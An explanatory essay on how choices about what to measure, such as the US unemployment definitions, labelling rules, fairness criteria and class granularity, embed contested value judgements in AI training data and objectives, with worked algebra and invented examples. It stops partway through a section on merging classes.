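# How choices about what to measure become embedded values in AI training data

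## How statistical offices decide what to count, and how a dataset sets a model's objective

Training data are the examples from which developers build an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Before recording an example, somebody has to choose what to count, which categories to use, what recorded quantity will stand in for the thing of interest, and whose judgement decides the label. Government statistical offices faced the same choices long before computers, in censuses, national accounts and counts of the unemployed, and historians and sociologists have spent decades studying how the offices made them. Some of these choices depend on a contested value, meaning a judgement about what matters, or who should gain or lose, on which informed people disagree. A model trained on the resulting records can reproduce that judgement even if nobody on the project discussed it.

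### Who counts as unemployed

In October 2026 the US unemployment rate stood at 4.1 percent, or 7.1 million people, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The figure comes from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. The agency uses answers about work and job search to classify everyone aged 16 or over as employed, unemployed, or outside the labour force. It counts people as unemployed if they had no employment in the survey week, were available for work, and had made a specific, active effort to find a job in the four weeks ending with that week. The rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the total number of employed and unemployed people.

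The detailed rules change how many people are classified. Anyone who does paid work during the week counts as employed, whether for three hours or sixty. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions* page treats sending out a résumé as active search but not reading job advertisements, because reading alone cannot put a jobseeker in touch with an employer. Workers who expect recall from a temporary layoff count as unemployed even if they are not looking for work. When someone fits two groups at once, having a job takes precedence over looking for one, and looking for one takes precedence over everything else. Counting benefit claims instead, as some countries do, would have produced a much smaller number, since only about a third of unemployed Americans received regular unemployment benefits in the decade before 2015.

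Another 6.0 million people wanted a job in October 2026 but were not counted as unemployed, because they had not searched in the previous four weeks or could not start work. Adding all of them to both the unemployed and the labor force would raise the unemployment rate to 7.4 percent. They included 448,000 "discouraged workers", who were available and had looked within the past year but had stopped because they believed there were no jobs for them.

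The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes six unemployment rates every month, labelled U-1 to U-6, each based on a different definition. U-3 is the official rate. For October, U-1, which covers only people unemployed for 15 weeks or longer, was 1.9 percent. U-4 adds discouraged workers to the official count and was 4.4 percent. U-5 (5.1 percent) adds everyone else who wanted work, was available and had looked in the past year, and U-6 (7.9 percent) also includes part-timers who want full-time jobs. The Ludwig Institute for Shared Economic Prosperity, a research organization, uses a broader definition that also counts people with too few hours or very low pay. It put "functional unemployment" at 23.5 percent in November, according to *Nearly One in Four in U.S. Labor Force Is Functionally Unemployed* (The Intellectualist, 2026).

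Changing the definition of unemployment shifts the level of the rate but usually doesn't change how states compare. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Alternative Measures of Labor Underutilization for States*, which covers the year to mid-2025, found that the six rates generally move together over time and that states low on one tend to be low on the rest. Ohio and Washington state were an exception. Ohio had the higher official rate (U-3), 4.7 percent against 4.5, but the lower U-6, 7.9 against 8.7. State samples are small, and a gap of 0.2 points may well be noise. Still, an official distributing retraining money by U-3 would put Ohio ahead of Washington, and using U-6 would reverse the order. The FRED Blog's *Geographic differences in unemployment definitions* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, mapped all six rates and found only five places in the darkest band on both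 the U-1 and the U-6 map: California, Connecticut, Oregon, Washington and the District of Columbia.

The definition also affects how people read the news. In November 2026 the official rate fell to 4.0 percent in a month when employers cut 6,000 jobs. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributed the fall to people leaving the labour force, which shrank by about 178,000. Under the search test, a person who gives up looking for work is no longer counted as unemployed, and neither is a person who finds work. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, doubts that the labour force is shrinking yet. That caution seems reasonable, because the agency estimates that a monthly change in employment in the household survey must reach about 650,000 to be statistically significant. November may therefore be a poor example of how the search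 test can lower the unemployment rate.

The International Conference of Labour Statisticians' *Resolution to amend the 19th ICLS resolution concerning statistics of work* (2023) keeps the rule that one hour of paid work is enough to count someone as employed, so that the figures cover casual and sporadic jobs and capture every input of labour into production. This threshold makes sense for measuring national output, but someone trying to measure hardship would have little reason to choose it. The resolution also classes cooking, cleaning, childcare and the care of elderly relatives in one's own household as work but not as employment, so a full-time unpaid carer who is not looking for a paid job is counted outside the labour force. The preamble to the conference's *Resolution concerning statistics of work, employment and labour underutilization* (2013) acknowledges that the relevance of any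 measure of work depends on a country's society, its labour markets and the needs of users.

### Agreeing on a convention before measuring

Alain Desrosières (1940–2013), a statistician and sociologist at INSEE, the French national statistics institute, wrote that "to quantify is to invent a convention and then to measure" (translated by Diaz-Bone and Didier in *The Sociology of Quantification*, 2016). Interviewers cannot count the unemployed until somebody has decided who qualifies as unemployed. That takes an agreement to treat different cases as the same so that they can be added up, which Desrosières called a convention of equivalence. U-3, for example, counts an engineer between contracts, a school-leaver who has just sent off a first application and a welder waiting for a recall date as one unemployed person each, though they have little in common.

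Desrosières analysed statistics without debunking them. In the 1970s INSEE asked him to revise France's socio-professional categories, which dated from the 1940s. He studied their history and then rewrote them with colleagues. He held that a statistic is both conventional and real, a position that has its critics. Whether or not one agrees with him, it is easy to accept that a count can be plainly right or wrong once the convention is in place, since an interviewer can misrecord an answer or a sample can miss people.

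The search test is a convention, but there are reasons behind it, and changing the definition would break comparison with earlier years. The monthly US survey began in 1940, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics says its concepts have been under almost continuous review since then and have been modified but not substantially altered.

Theodore Porter, a historian of science, offered a different explanation for why officials hold on to published rules. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), he argued that officials turn to numbers when their authority is weak. A formula gives unelected officials a defence against the charge of bias that personal judgement invites, but it does not guarantee an impartial result. Porter described how the US Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation, rival builders of dams and waterworks, each produced cost-benefit analyses that favoured its own interests. AI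 companies are in a similar position because they are also unelected and a benchmark score is easier to defend in public than a judgement call.

In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star treated classifications as infrastructure. Once forms, software, budgets and working habits depend on a set of categories, people stop noticing the categories, and replacing them becomes expensive. Anyone who later uses the records inherits those categories. Ciston (2025), in a field guide to machine learning datasets, describes research by Wouter Van Rossem and Annalisa Pelizza on how European states registered migrants. The states recorded education and marital status in differing detail, and the two researchers traced the differences to how each state perceived the people it was registering. An engineer who merged those files would carry these perceptions into the combined dataset.

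### Where data enter a language model

A machine learning dataset is, at its simplest, a table. In Ciston's vocabulary, each row is an instance (one photograph, say), each column is a feature of it, and one column may hold a label such as "dog" or "cat". A model is a formula containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training means adjusting those numbers until the formula's output matches the desired output. Someone had to record that desired output under some rule, so the earlier discussion of unemployment applies to it as well.

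Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, go through several rounds of this, and the data choices differ from round to round.

Developers begin by collecting an enormous quantity of text and deciding which of it to keep. They then train the model to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, from the words before it. The next word in the document serves as the label, so nobody has to write labels at this stage. The rules for which pages to keep therefore also determine what counts as a right answer. If a filter removes most of the pages written in some dialect, the model gets fewer chances to learn how sentences in that dialect continue.

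Developers use explicit labels when they want something more specific. They may pay people to mark comments as hateful or acceptable, or to write good answers for the model to imitate. In training and testing, they treat these labels as correct, or "ground truth." Labels can also affect later stages of development. A team that trains a small classifier on pages labeled "acceptable" and "unacceptable" may then use it to filter the text for the next large model.

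In preference comparisons, a person or another AI model sees two responses to the same request and picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these picks to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. "Better" is a construct, meaning something one wants to measure but cannot observe directly. One response can be kinder but less accurate than the other, or safer but less useful. Which one wins then depends on the instructions someone gave the annotators, or on the annotators' own taste if the instructions don't cover the case.

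With a grading rubric, developers write the criteria in advance. A rubric for medical answers might award three points for naming the likely cause and one for advising a visit to a doctor. A human or a second language model then grades the answers. Developers can use the scores as rewards during training and to choose which version of a model to release, so the same criteria may shape the model at both stages.

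Researchers have begun to treat these steps as measurement in the social scientist's sense. Jacobs and Wallach's *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) brought in measurement models, which are statistical models that link an unobservable construct to observable data. Their standard example is socioeconomic status, which an analyst has to infer from recorded properties of a person. The operationalization is the rule that turns the construct into recorded values, and much of their argument concerns cases where those values do not match the construct. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies their framework to language models used as judges. It separates reliability (whether the scores would stay stable if the grading were repeated) from construct validity (whether the scores capture the quality in question). A judge model that always prefers the longer answer could be perfectly reliable, but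 its scores would reflect length rather than the quality it was meant to judge.

*Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) sets out an order of work in which researchers start with a vague construct such as unfairness, define it for the setting at hand, develop procedures for labelling and scoring, and only then apply them to a dataset to get numbers. This order comes from political science, but it is nearly the same as Desrosières's. Measurement theorists mostly ask whether the rule fits the construct, while Desrosières was at least as interested in who agreed to the rule.

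### How the labelling rule fixes what training aims at

The link between a labelling rule and a trained model can be stated exactly, with a short piece of algebra.

Take a situation: a person's month, or a request together with a response. A rule c turns the situation into a label, Y_c. The model does not see the whole situation, only some recorded features of it, X, and from those it computes a prediction f(X). A loss function puts a number on how far the prediction falls from the label. With squared loss, training looks for the f that makes this expected value as small as possible, using the average over the dataset as an estimate of it:

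E[(f(X) − Y_c)²]

That expression is the objective. The rule c sits inside it, and nothing in it refers to what the developers were hoping to measure.

To find the best possible f, write m_c(X) for E[Y_c | X], the average label among all cases that look the same to the model. Split the error into two pieces, f(X) − m_c(X) and m_c(X) − Y_c, then square the sum and take the average. The cross term disappears, because among cases with the same X the second piece averages to zero. What remains is

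E[(f(X) − Y_c)²] = E[(f(X) − m_c(X))²] + E[(m_c(X) − Y_c)²]

The last term does not contain f, so training cannot change it. The term before it is never negative, and it is zero when f equals m_c. The best predictor under squared loss is therefore E[Y_c | X], the average of what the rule produces for a given X.

If another rule, d, replaces c, the best predictor changes by E[Y_d − Y_c | X], the average difference between the two rules' labels among cases with the same X. Unless that average is zero for every X, the best predictor under d differs from the one under c, and collecting more data under c only brings the trained model closer to m_c. If the developers should have used d, a mean squared gap of E[(m_c(X) − m_d(X))²] remains however large the dataset grows. Random labelling mistakes that average to zero among similar cases matter less as the dataset grows, but this gap is a systematic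 error that persists even when every annotator follows c faithfully.

In an invented example, a city can afford one job centre and wants a model that predicts unemployment from a resident's district alone, using a dataset of ten residents. Rule c is the official US definition of unemployment, U-3. Rule d gives a 1 to everyone counted in the numerator of U-6, the broadest official measure.

| Resident | District | Situation in the survey week | Rule c | Rule d |
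|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | North | No job, applied for two last week, can start now | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | North | Temporarily laid off, expects recall, not searching | 1 | 1 |
| Cora | North | Works full time | 0 | 0 |
| Dev | North | Has a full-time job, off sick | 0 | 0 |
| Ed | North | Retired, does not want a job | 0 | 0 |
| Fay | South | No job, had an interview last week, can start now | 1 | 1 |
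| Gus | South | No job, wants one and can start, gave up looking five months ago because there seemed to be none | 0 | 1 |
| Hana | South | No job, wants one and can start, stopped looking three months ago when her car broke down | 0 | 1 |
| Ivo | South | Worked six paid hours, wants full-time work and can start, cannot find it | 0 | 1 |
| Jo | South | Cares for her father unpaid, does not want a paid job | 0 | 0 |

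Under rule c, the best prediction is 0.4 for North and 0.2 for South, and the job centre goes to North. Under rule d, the prediction for North stays at 0.4 but the one for South rises to 0.8, and the centre goes to South. These are shares of all residents, whereas official unemployment rates are shares of the labour force. Copying every row a million times would not change any of these predictions.

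Testing will not expose the problem if the test labels come from the same rule as the training labels. The c-trained model has an average squared loss of 0.20 against labels made under c, while the d-trained model has a loss of 0.38. An engineer who trusted this test would discard the d-trained model, which had identified Gus, Hana and Ivo.

Richer features would not help them either. If the model also had each person's paid hours and the date of their last job application, its predictions would become more accurate, but only as predictions of c. It could then identify people like Gus individually and give each of them a prediction near zero.

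The two districts swap places because the example deliberately puts all the disagreement between the rules in South. Real US states mostly keep their order from one definition to another. How much a change of rule matters in practice depends on whether the disagreements cluster in groups that the model can tell apart.

The algebra also describes the optimum that training pushes a model toward, but a real model may not reach it, because its capacity and data are limited and later training can partly undo earlier training. Squared loss is also a choice, and other losses have different optima, though these still depend on the rule. With absolute loss, the best predictor is the median label. Under rule c the median is 0 in both districts, so the model would predict no difference between them. Next-word training normally uses a logarithmic loss, for which the optimum is the probability of each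 possible next word, given the words before it, in the text included under the selection rule.

The algebra gives no reason to choose c over d. A city has reason to count only people who are searching if it wants the centre to match active jobseekers with vacancies, but it has reason to count Gus if it wants to reach people who have given up.

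## When a choice about measurement is also a choice about values

No amount of data about its residents will tell the city whether Gus should count as unemployed. Plenty of measurement choices are nothing like this. Recording heights in inches rather than centimetres makes no difference to anybody. The argument that some choices of measure put values into a model rests on four premises:

1. A construct often has several defensible measures.
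2. Those measures disagree about cases that affect who gains, who loses or who gets noticed.
3. Evidence alone does not pick one of them.
4. Training pushes the model toward whichever one the developers picked.

If all four premises are true of a dataset, its makers' choice of what to measure has put a value judgement into the training objective. Each premise has serious critics, though, and the critics are right about some datasets.

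### Real quantities and agreed definitions

Measurement realists hold that a quantity exists before anyone measures it, so rival measures are better or worse attempts at one true value. In 2004, the psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues gave a strict version of this view, in which a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in the attribute cause differences in the scores. If two measures disagree, either one is faulty or they measure different things.

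Desrosières called the statistical version metrological realism. Barbieri's *Statistics, Reality, Truth* traces it to astronomy. Around 1800, astronomers had many imprecise readings of each star's position, and mathematicians showed them how to combine the readings into an estimate of the true one. Adolphe Quetelet, a Belgian astronomer turned statistician, applied the method to people. He treated the "average man" as real and living individuals as imprecise readings of him. Unlike a star's position, however, the average man does not exist. European Union law still requires official statistics to measure "as faithfully, accurately and consistently as possible the reality" they are meant to represent.

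Barbieri, who works at Italy's statistical office, thinks Quetelet was naive but worries more about the opposite mistake of believing that every description creates its own reality. If that were true, every figure would be accurate and nobody could expose a false one. The same problem arises for anyone who wants to say a dataset contains errors.

Conventionalists reply that the agreed rule comes first. Desrosières wanted to treat statistics as both real and conventional. His *How to be Real and Conventional* (2009) examines six quality criteria that European statistical offices specified in the 1990s: relevance, accuracy, timeliness, accessibility, comparability and coherence. By separating relevance (whether the figure answers the user's question) from accuracy (whether it is close to the true value), the offices implied that the object was already settled when measurement began. Users want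 to read statistics that way, but Desrosières considered it a problem. Machine learning has a similar division of labour. A leaderboard reports accuracy against a set of labels, and deciding whether those labels are worth predicting is treated as someone else's job.

The first premise is compatible with realism. The number of people who looked for work last month and the number who want a job are both real, but no fact makes one of them *unemployment*. Realists can refute the premise only where theory or experiment singles out one quantity as what the word refers to.

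The same terrain can be classified in more than one defensible way. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, describe a project that trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain. The model reached only 74 percent accuracy, so the investigators regrouped the same pixels into five broader classes and trained a new classifier, which reached 92 percent. Both maps describe real terrain, and the higher score doesn't make the five-class map better, since five classes are easier to tell apart than 14 and a rover may need the distinctions lost in the regrouping.

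### When rival measures agree

If several measures of a construct nearly always give the same result, the choice between them matters little. This is mostly true of the official US unemployment rates across states. Psychologists call such agreement convergent validity and treat it as evidence that the measures capture the same thing.

Two measures can match closely overall and still give different results for individuals. Suppose a programme has places for the neediest tenth of people, and two scores of need follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9, which is high for social science. About 31 percent of the people who get a place under one score would miss out under the other.

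Measures can also agree because they share a fault. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines social measures computed from embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent a text. Some researchers measure novelty by the distance between two papers' embeddings, but a large distance may reflect a new idea or merely unfamiliar jargon. Two such scores could agree very well because both respond to jargon. Li and colleagues therefore also ask for discriminant validity, which means that a measure should not change when something irrelevant does. In *Is Well-being a Number?*, the philosopher Anna Alexandrova makes a related complaint that psychologists test well-being questionnaires mostly against similar questionnaires or readily observable behaviour.

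Choosing between rival measures has little effect when they agree about the people a model will sort, whatever values motivated the choice. Checking for this agreement requires comparing the measures within each group, because they can correlate highly overall and still disagree about some groups.

### How far validity tests go

Tests of construct validity offer the best hope of choosing a measure based on evidence. Jacobs and Wallach list seven kinds in *Measurement and Fairness*, and a score for the toxicity of online comments can illustrate them. The score has face validity if it looks plausible to a knowledgeable reader, and content validity if it covers the whole construct, threats as well as insults. It has convergent validity if it correlates with other toxicity measures, and discriminant validity if it doesn't rise merely because a comment is long or in dialect. It has predictive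 validity if it forecasts related outcomes, such as people leaving a discussion, and hypothesis validity if it supports what researchers already have good reason to believe about online abuse. Consequential validity concerns what happens once people start using the score.

These tests can eliminate bad measures. A score that tracks only the length of a comment will fail several of them. But testing content validity requires first deciding what toxicity includes, and testing predictive validity requires first deciding which outcome matters. A platform might check how well scores predict whether targets of abuse leave, or how well they predict complaints from all users, and the best score could be different in each case.

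Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, argued in a 1989 chapter that a judgement of validity must consider the value implications of a score's interpretation and the social consequences of its use. Borsboom and colleagues objected that this overloads the concept, and that whether a test measures an attribute is a separate question from whether people should use it. Even under their narrower definition, evidence of validity doesn't determine which attribute to measure. If one score were a valid measure of rudeness and another a valid measure of harm, the platform would still have to choose between them.

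Collecting more unlabelled text won't help either, as Li and colleagues show by adapting an existing proof. Suppose every text depends on two hidden numbers, h for how hateful it is and z for how strongly it uses a dialect. The two are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution. Now define

u = (h + z)/√2 and v = (h − z)/√2

The factors u and v are also independent and standard normal. A model that draws u and v, computes h and z from them, and then writes the text as before will produce exactly the same texts with the same probabilities. The texts alone therefore cannot show whether a learner has found hatefulness or an equal mixture of hatefulness and dialect. The proof assumes normally distributed hidden factors and no labels or other constraints. Labels can distinguish the two possibilities, but the labelling rule then determines which one the learner finds.

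### Borderline labels and the cost of being wrong

Defenders of the value-free ideal accept that values may guide what scientists study and what society does with the results, but they want to keep moral and political values out of the reasoning in between. Critics have long answered with the argument from inductive risk, which holds that how much evidence someone should demand before accepting a claim depends on how bad a mistake would be.

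Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, argued in 2000 that value judgments affect how scientists describe data as well as what they conclude from it. In one of her examples, different groups of pathologists counted different numbers of tumours on the same rat liver slides, which came from an experiment on dioxin, a toxic pollutant. A pathologist who calls doubtful slides cancerous is more likely to exaggerate the danger and encourage needless regulation, while one who calls them harmless is more likely to understate the danger and leave people exposed.

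Annotators are in the pathologists' position. Let p be the probability that an item really belongs to the class, a the cost of a false alarm and m the cost of a miss. Applying the label has an expected cost of (1 − p)a, and withholding it has an expected cost of pm. Applying it is cheaper when

p > a / (a + m)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the annotator should apply the label when the probability that it fits is above 50 percent. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold drops to 10 percent. Evidence about the item is the basis for the probability, but judging how bad each error is requires a view about whose losses matter and how much.

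Högberg and colleagues describe a well-known mushroom dataset whose labels came from an Audubon Society field guide. Mushrooms of unknown edibility were classed as poisonous. That judgement is plainly right for someone picking mushrooms to eat. But the dataset does not record which mushrooms had unknown edibility, and researchers have treated "edible" and "poisonous" as ground truth ever since.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave a good answer to the problem of inductive risk in 1956: scientists can report probabilities and let other people weigh the consequences. Developers can do something similar by storing the share of annotators who chose each label and having the model output a probability. This removes much of the value judgement from the labels, but not all of it, because each annotator still had to choose a label, often under instructions about what to do when in doubt.

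Alexandrova's *Can the science of well-being be objective?* uses the term "mixed claim" for an empirical generalization about something whose definition relies on a normative standard, such as "Long commutes reduce well-being." Researchers can test that claim, but only after taking a view on what it is for a life to go well. In LSE's *Value-Added Science*, she distinguishes mixed claims from inductive risk and from underdetermination, where values decide between theories because the facts don't. Better evidence reduces the problem of inductive risk in labeling because fewer cases are doubtful, but it doesn't remove the value judgement from a mixed claim, because that judgement is part of what the variable means. "This comment has a 70 percent chance of being toxic" follows Jeffrey's advice by giving a probability, but it is still a mixed claim because the definition of "toxic" relies on a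 normative standard.

One way to try to avoid the value judgement is to treat the word as a technical term, so that "well-being" means only a score on a certain questionnaire. Alexandrova mentions this manoeuvre in an interview, 3:16 AM's *On the Science of Wellbeing*, and calls neutrality "hopeless" for the social, environmental and medical sciences. The manoeuvre works in theory but fails once a ministry spends money to raise the score, because the ministry is paying for well-being in the ordinary sense. Likewise, a company that deletes comments labelled "toxic" is relying on the ordinary meaning of the word. Alexandrova would keep mixed claims in science and regulate their use. According to her *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, their legitimacy comes from openness, the inclusion of the relevant parties and attention to conflicts of values, rather than from finding the correct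 theory of well-being.

Gabbrielle Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* applies these arguments to machine learning, using the example of programs that predict whether defendants will reoffend. She argues that values enter through the learning itself, not only through the data and the decisions people base on the output. In her view, a program's inferences face underdetermination and inductive risk, as human inferences do, and aspects of its design are inherently value-laden. The third premise requires much less than this, since someone could think the learning algorithm is perfectly neutral and still accept that evidence did not determine its target.

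*Demarcating value demarcation in ML* describes the value-free ideal in machine learning as "dead and buried" and turns to how to tell legitimate value influences from illegitimate ones. That may dismiss the ideal too quickly, because Jeffrey's remedy takes little effort and would improve many datasets.

### Fixing the purpose first

The strongest objection to the third premise comes from a more practical critic, who will say that once the city has stated what its job centre is for, the right definition of unemployment follows and no value judgement remains in the labels. This is partly correct, because choosing the measure can become a technical job when people have agreed on a specific purpose.

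The value judgement may then have moved into the purpose, which is often a better place for it, since residents can argue about what a job centre is for more easily than about a column in a spreadsheet. But many purposes are too vague to settle what to measure. Even when the purpose is as specific as choosing a landing site on Mars, mission planners would have to decide how accurate a classifier must be before they trust it and which distinctions between terrains are critical, as Högberg and colleagues point out.

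Salais (2016), in *Quantification and Objectivity*, discusses *Welfare*, Frederick Wiseman's documentary about a welfare office in the United States. The office exists to help people in need, and its rules define need by criteria such as a minimum income threshold. Salais imagines a case in which both the clerk and the applicant know that income is irrelevant, because the man needs decent housing and no landlord will rent it to him. This is Salais's reading of the scene, which the film does not establish. The example still shows that people can agree on a purpose without that purpose determining the rule. Salais writes that such rules, taken one at a time, are not scientific axioms, and that other choices would have led to another judgement.

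Datasets are also reused for purposes they weren't collected for. Högberg and colleagues mention the UCI Adult dataset, which its creators collected to demonstrate visualization software. Researchers have since applied it far beyond that. A purpose that justified the original choices about what to measure doesn't justify relying on those choices in later, unrelated uses.

### Why a model needs a reference standard

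The last premise, that training pushes a model toward the chosen measure, follows mathematically from the loss function. Critics can object that much of modern training uses no human labels, so nobody has chosen a measure for the model to approach.

*Assessing biases, relaxing moralism* (Jaton, 2021) argues that people supply a standard even when an algorithm learns without labels. Florian Jaton, a sociologist of science at the University of Lausanne, looked at four award-winning papers on these "unsupervised" algorithms for images. All four used human-labeled datasets to prove that their algorithms worked. He also cites a study by Anja Bechmann and Geoffrey Bowker, who applied an unsupervised program to Facebook data and recorded their own interventions. They had to set the number of topics, clean the data with some idea of what a meaningful cluster would look like, and interpret the clusters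 by hand.

Jaton's larger point is that a reference standard is a necessity and not a fault. He borrows a 1980 argument from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. Items with three yes-or-no features come in eight kinds, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for sorting them into two classes. After a learner has seen labels for six of the kinds, four rules still fit. For either of the remaining kinds, two of those rules put it in one class and two put it in the other. A learner with no preference among rules can therefore only repeat the labels it has seen. Mitchell called any such preference a bias, and Jaton concludes that a bias-free machine learning algorithm is an oxymoron.

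Jaton uses "bias" more broadly than Mitchell, for whom it means a preference among rules that fit the labels equally well. Jaton applies the word to the labels themselves. His conclusion about labels doesn't depend on Mitchell's definition, because a learner needs a target before its answers can be right or wrong. Every dataset therefore involves human choices, and finding them is not evidence of wrongdoing. Jaton prefers to ask whether the team noticed its alternatives and looked into them. "It could be otherwise", he writes of such projects, but few of their published accounts describe the options the team rejected.

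### Error, bias and contested values

In statistics, bias is a systematic departure from the correct answer, so it presupposes that there is one. It differs from random error, such as an annotator clicking the wrong button. Critics of AI often use "bias" for every kind of problem with data, which hides such differences. Högberg and colleagues describe a catalogue of "fresh" craters on Mars that counted a crater as fresh only if an earlier image showed the same spot without it. Some recent craters had no earlier image and were probably counted as old. This is bias in the statistical sense, because each crater formed at a particular time and the rule gets some of the times wrong in a predictable direction. There is no comparable fact about whether someone who has given up looking for work is unemployed.

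Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop working once people make it a target. For example, a school that teaches to the test raises its scores without teaching more. This problem comes from pressure on the measure and can arise even when everyone agrees about what they want. It differs from a contested value, which is present in the choice of measure before anyone tries to game it.

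The sociologist Benbouzid (2022) argues in *L'équité dans la machine* that researchers on fair machine learning have given "bias" a second meaning. In the realist sense, bias is a gap between the model and the ground truth. But if an unjust society produced the ground truth, a model with no gap will reproduce the injustice. In the second sense, bias is a departure from a norm of justice, which someone has to define. Benbouzid sees this as a break with metrological realism in machine learning.

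His main example is COMPAS, software that some US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that its rates of false positives and false negatives differed between racial groups. Northpointe, the company that made it, replied that the relevant test was whether its predictions were equally accurate for each group. Both could be right, as an invented example shows. Two groups have 100 people each, with 50 future reoffenders in one and 20 in the other. In each group, the software flags 60 percent of the reoffenders, and 60 percent of the people it flags go on to reoffend.

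| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 50 | 20 |
| People flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders among those flagged | 30 | 12 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

Flagged people reoffend at the same rate in both groups, but a person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group A. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved in 2016 that every risk score has this kind of conflict unless the groups reoffend at equal rates or the predictions are perfect. So there are several defensible ways to measure fairness, which lead to different people going to jail, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one of them.

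Benbouzid concludes that an ethically acceptable algorithm can only be "reasonably partial", meaning that its designer takes a side and justifies it. This fits the case of COMPAS well but goes too far as a claim about bias in general, since the crater catalogue can be corrected with more photographs, without a theory of justice. He also describes a community of researchers, whose debates may have little influence on what companies do.

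### Causes, presuppositions and beneficiaries

The four premises don't establish that the choice of measure was a value judgement. If evidence didn't determine the choice, then budget, habit or chance might have, and a value judgement seems to require someone to make it.

A choice can "carry a value" because a value caused it, because it presupposes one, or because it serves one. The compiler of the mushroom data labeled species of unknown edibility "poisonous", presumably out of caution, so a value probably caused that choice. The choice also presupposes a value, since it makes sense only if eating a poisonous mushroom is worse than wasting an edible one. And it serves the safety of foragers, though it misleads anyone studying which species contain toxins.

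A measurement choice made for practical reasons may or may not also be a choice about values. Högberg and colleagues describe how the makers of MNIST, a famous collection of handwritten digits, shrank the images from 128 by 128 pixels to 28 by 28 because the computers of the 1990s had so little memory. Thousands of classifiers now accept only tiny images, but the choice required no contentious assumption. A company that measured customer satisfaction only in English to save money would have an equally innocent motive, but its dataset would still serve English speakers, and treating the results as the views of all customers would assume that other customers matter less or think the same way.

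Each kind of claim needs its own evidence. Emails, minutes and interviews can show what caused a choice. To find what the choice presupposes, someone has to work out what a person would need to believe for the measure to be the right one. To find whom it serves, someone has to swap the measure and see who gains. The argument from the four premises establishes only presupposed values, so it doesn't justify accusing anyone of an agenda.

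Critics often add that the values enter silently. A choice should count as silent if later users of a dataset would not learn from their normal reading that there was an alternative, or if they can't recover what the alternative would have recorded. The dataset's makers may have hidden nothing, and may never have noticed the choice. By this standard, the choice behind the US unemployment rate is not silent, because the government publishes five alternative measures beside it. Users of the mushroom labels can't recover the unknown cases, so that choice is silent. A choice described in a technical appendix falls somewhere in between, depending on which users read it.

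### Temperature, well-being and toxicity

Temperature is mostly a counterexample to the argument that choices about measurement are also choices about values. Mercury and alcohol thermometers that give the same reading at two fixed points will differ slightly in between, because the liquids don't expand perfectly evenly. Early users therefore had several defensible scales. Thermodynamics later provided a definition that doesn't depend on any particular substance, so physicists could determine which thermometer was off and by how much. But developers of a model that issues heat warnings still have to decide which temperature to record. Afternoon highs matter most to people who work outdoors, while overnight lows matter most to elderly people in flats that never cool down.

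Well-being is the clearest example of how a choice about measurement can also be a choice about values. Twentieth-century economists equated it with satisfying preferences, according to CRASSH's *Anna Alexandrova on measuring well-being and alternatives to technocracy*. Psychologists may ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, or how they feel at random moments in the day. A nurse on gruelling shifts might feel low most of the time but rate her life highly and choose the same job again. If developers reward a chatbot for her mood after each conversation, it will learn to soothe her, but if they reward it for her satisfaction a year later, it may do better to tell her things she doesn't want to hear. Studies can show how each kind of advice affects each measure, but not which measure amounts to her doing well. There may be less disagreement in narrower settings such as hospices,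 where hardly anyone disputes that relief from pain is good for a patient.

Disagreements about toxicity can come from ordinary error or from contested values. Li and colleagues note criticism that toxicity measures often pick up dialect and genre. An annotator who doesn't know a dialect may read a friendly remark as hostile and would change the label once somebody explained it. That is bias under any sensible definition, and better-informed annotators can reduce it. Other disagreements remain after everyone has understood the comment. For example, annotators could disagree about whether an obscene, furious complaint about a landlord is more toxic than a courteous post proposing that an ethnic minority should lose the vote. A filter should remove the complaint and keep the post if "toxic" means rude, but do the reverse if it means harmful to the people under discussion. A platform that aims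 to keep people in the conversation would still have to decide which people to keep.

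## Categories and the people or things that do not fit them

A platform that has decided which people to keep in the conversation still has to sort their comments, perhaps into two classes, "toxic" and "acceptable", or into twenty. A classification system is a set of classes and a rule for putting each case into one of them. In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star write that an ideal system sorts by one consistent principle, has no overlapping classes and has a place for everything. They had never come across a working system that met all three conditions.

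The builders of a classification system have to decide where the boundaries fall, how fine the classes should be and what to do with people or things that fit none of them. They can put these in a residual category such as "other" or "unknown", merge them into a neighbouring class, or leave them out.

### Terrain and mushrooms

Using fewer classes can raise a model's score even if the model gets no better. In the Mars project that Högberg and colleagues describe, accuracy rose from 74 to 92 percent when the investigators went from 14 classes to five. Call the true class y and the model's answer ŷ, and let g(y) be the broad class that contains y. A correct answer stays correct after merging, and a wrong one becomes correct if the two confused terrains now share a class:

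P(g(ŷ) = g(y)) = P(ŷ = y) + P(ŷ ≠ y and g(ŷ) = g(y))

The last term cannot be negative, so merging classes never lowers accuracy, and with a single class every model scores 100 percent. The first Mars model got 26 of every 100 cases wrong. If 18 of those were mix-ups between terrains that now share a class, merging alone would account for the whole improvement. But the investigators also trained a new model, so the two percentages don't show how much of the gain came from merging. Merging the first model's answers into the new classes and scoring them again would show this.

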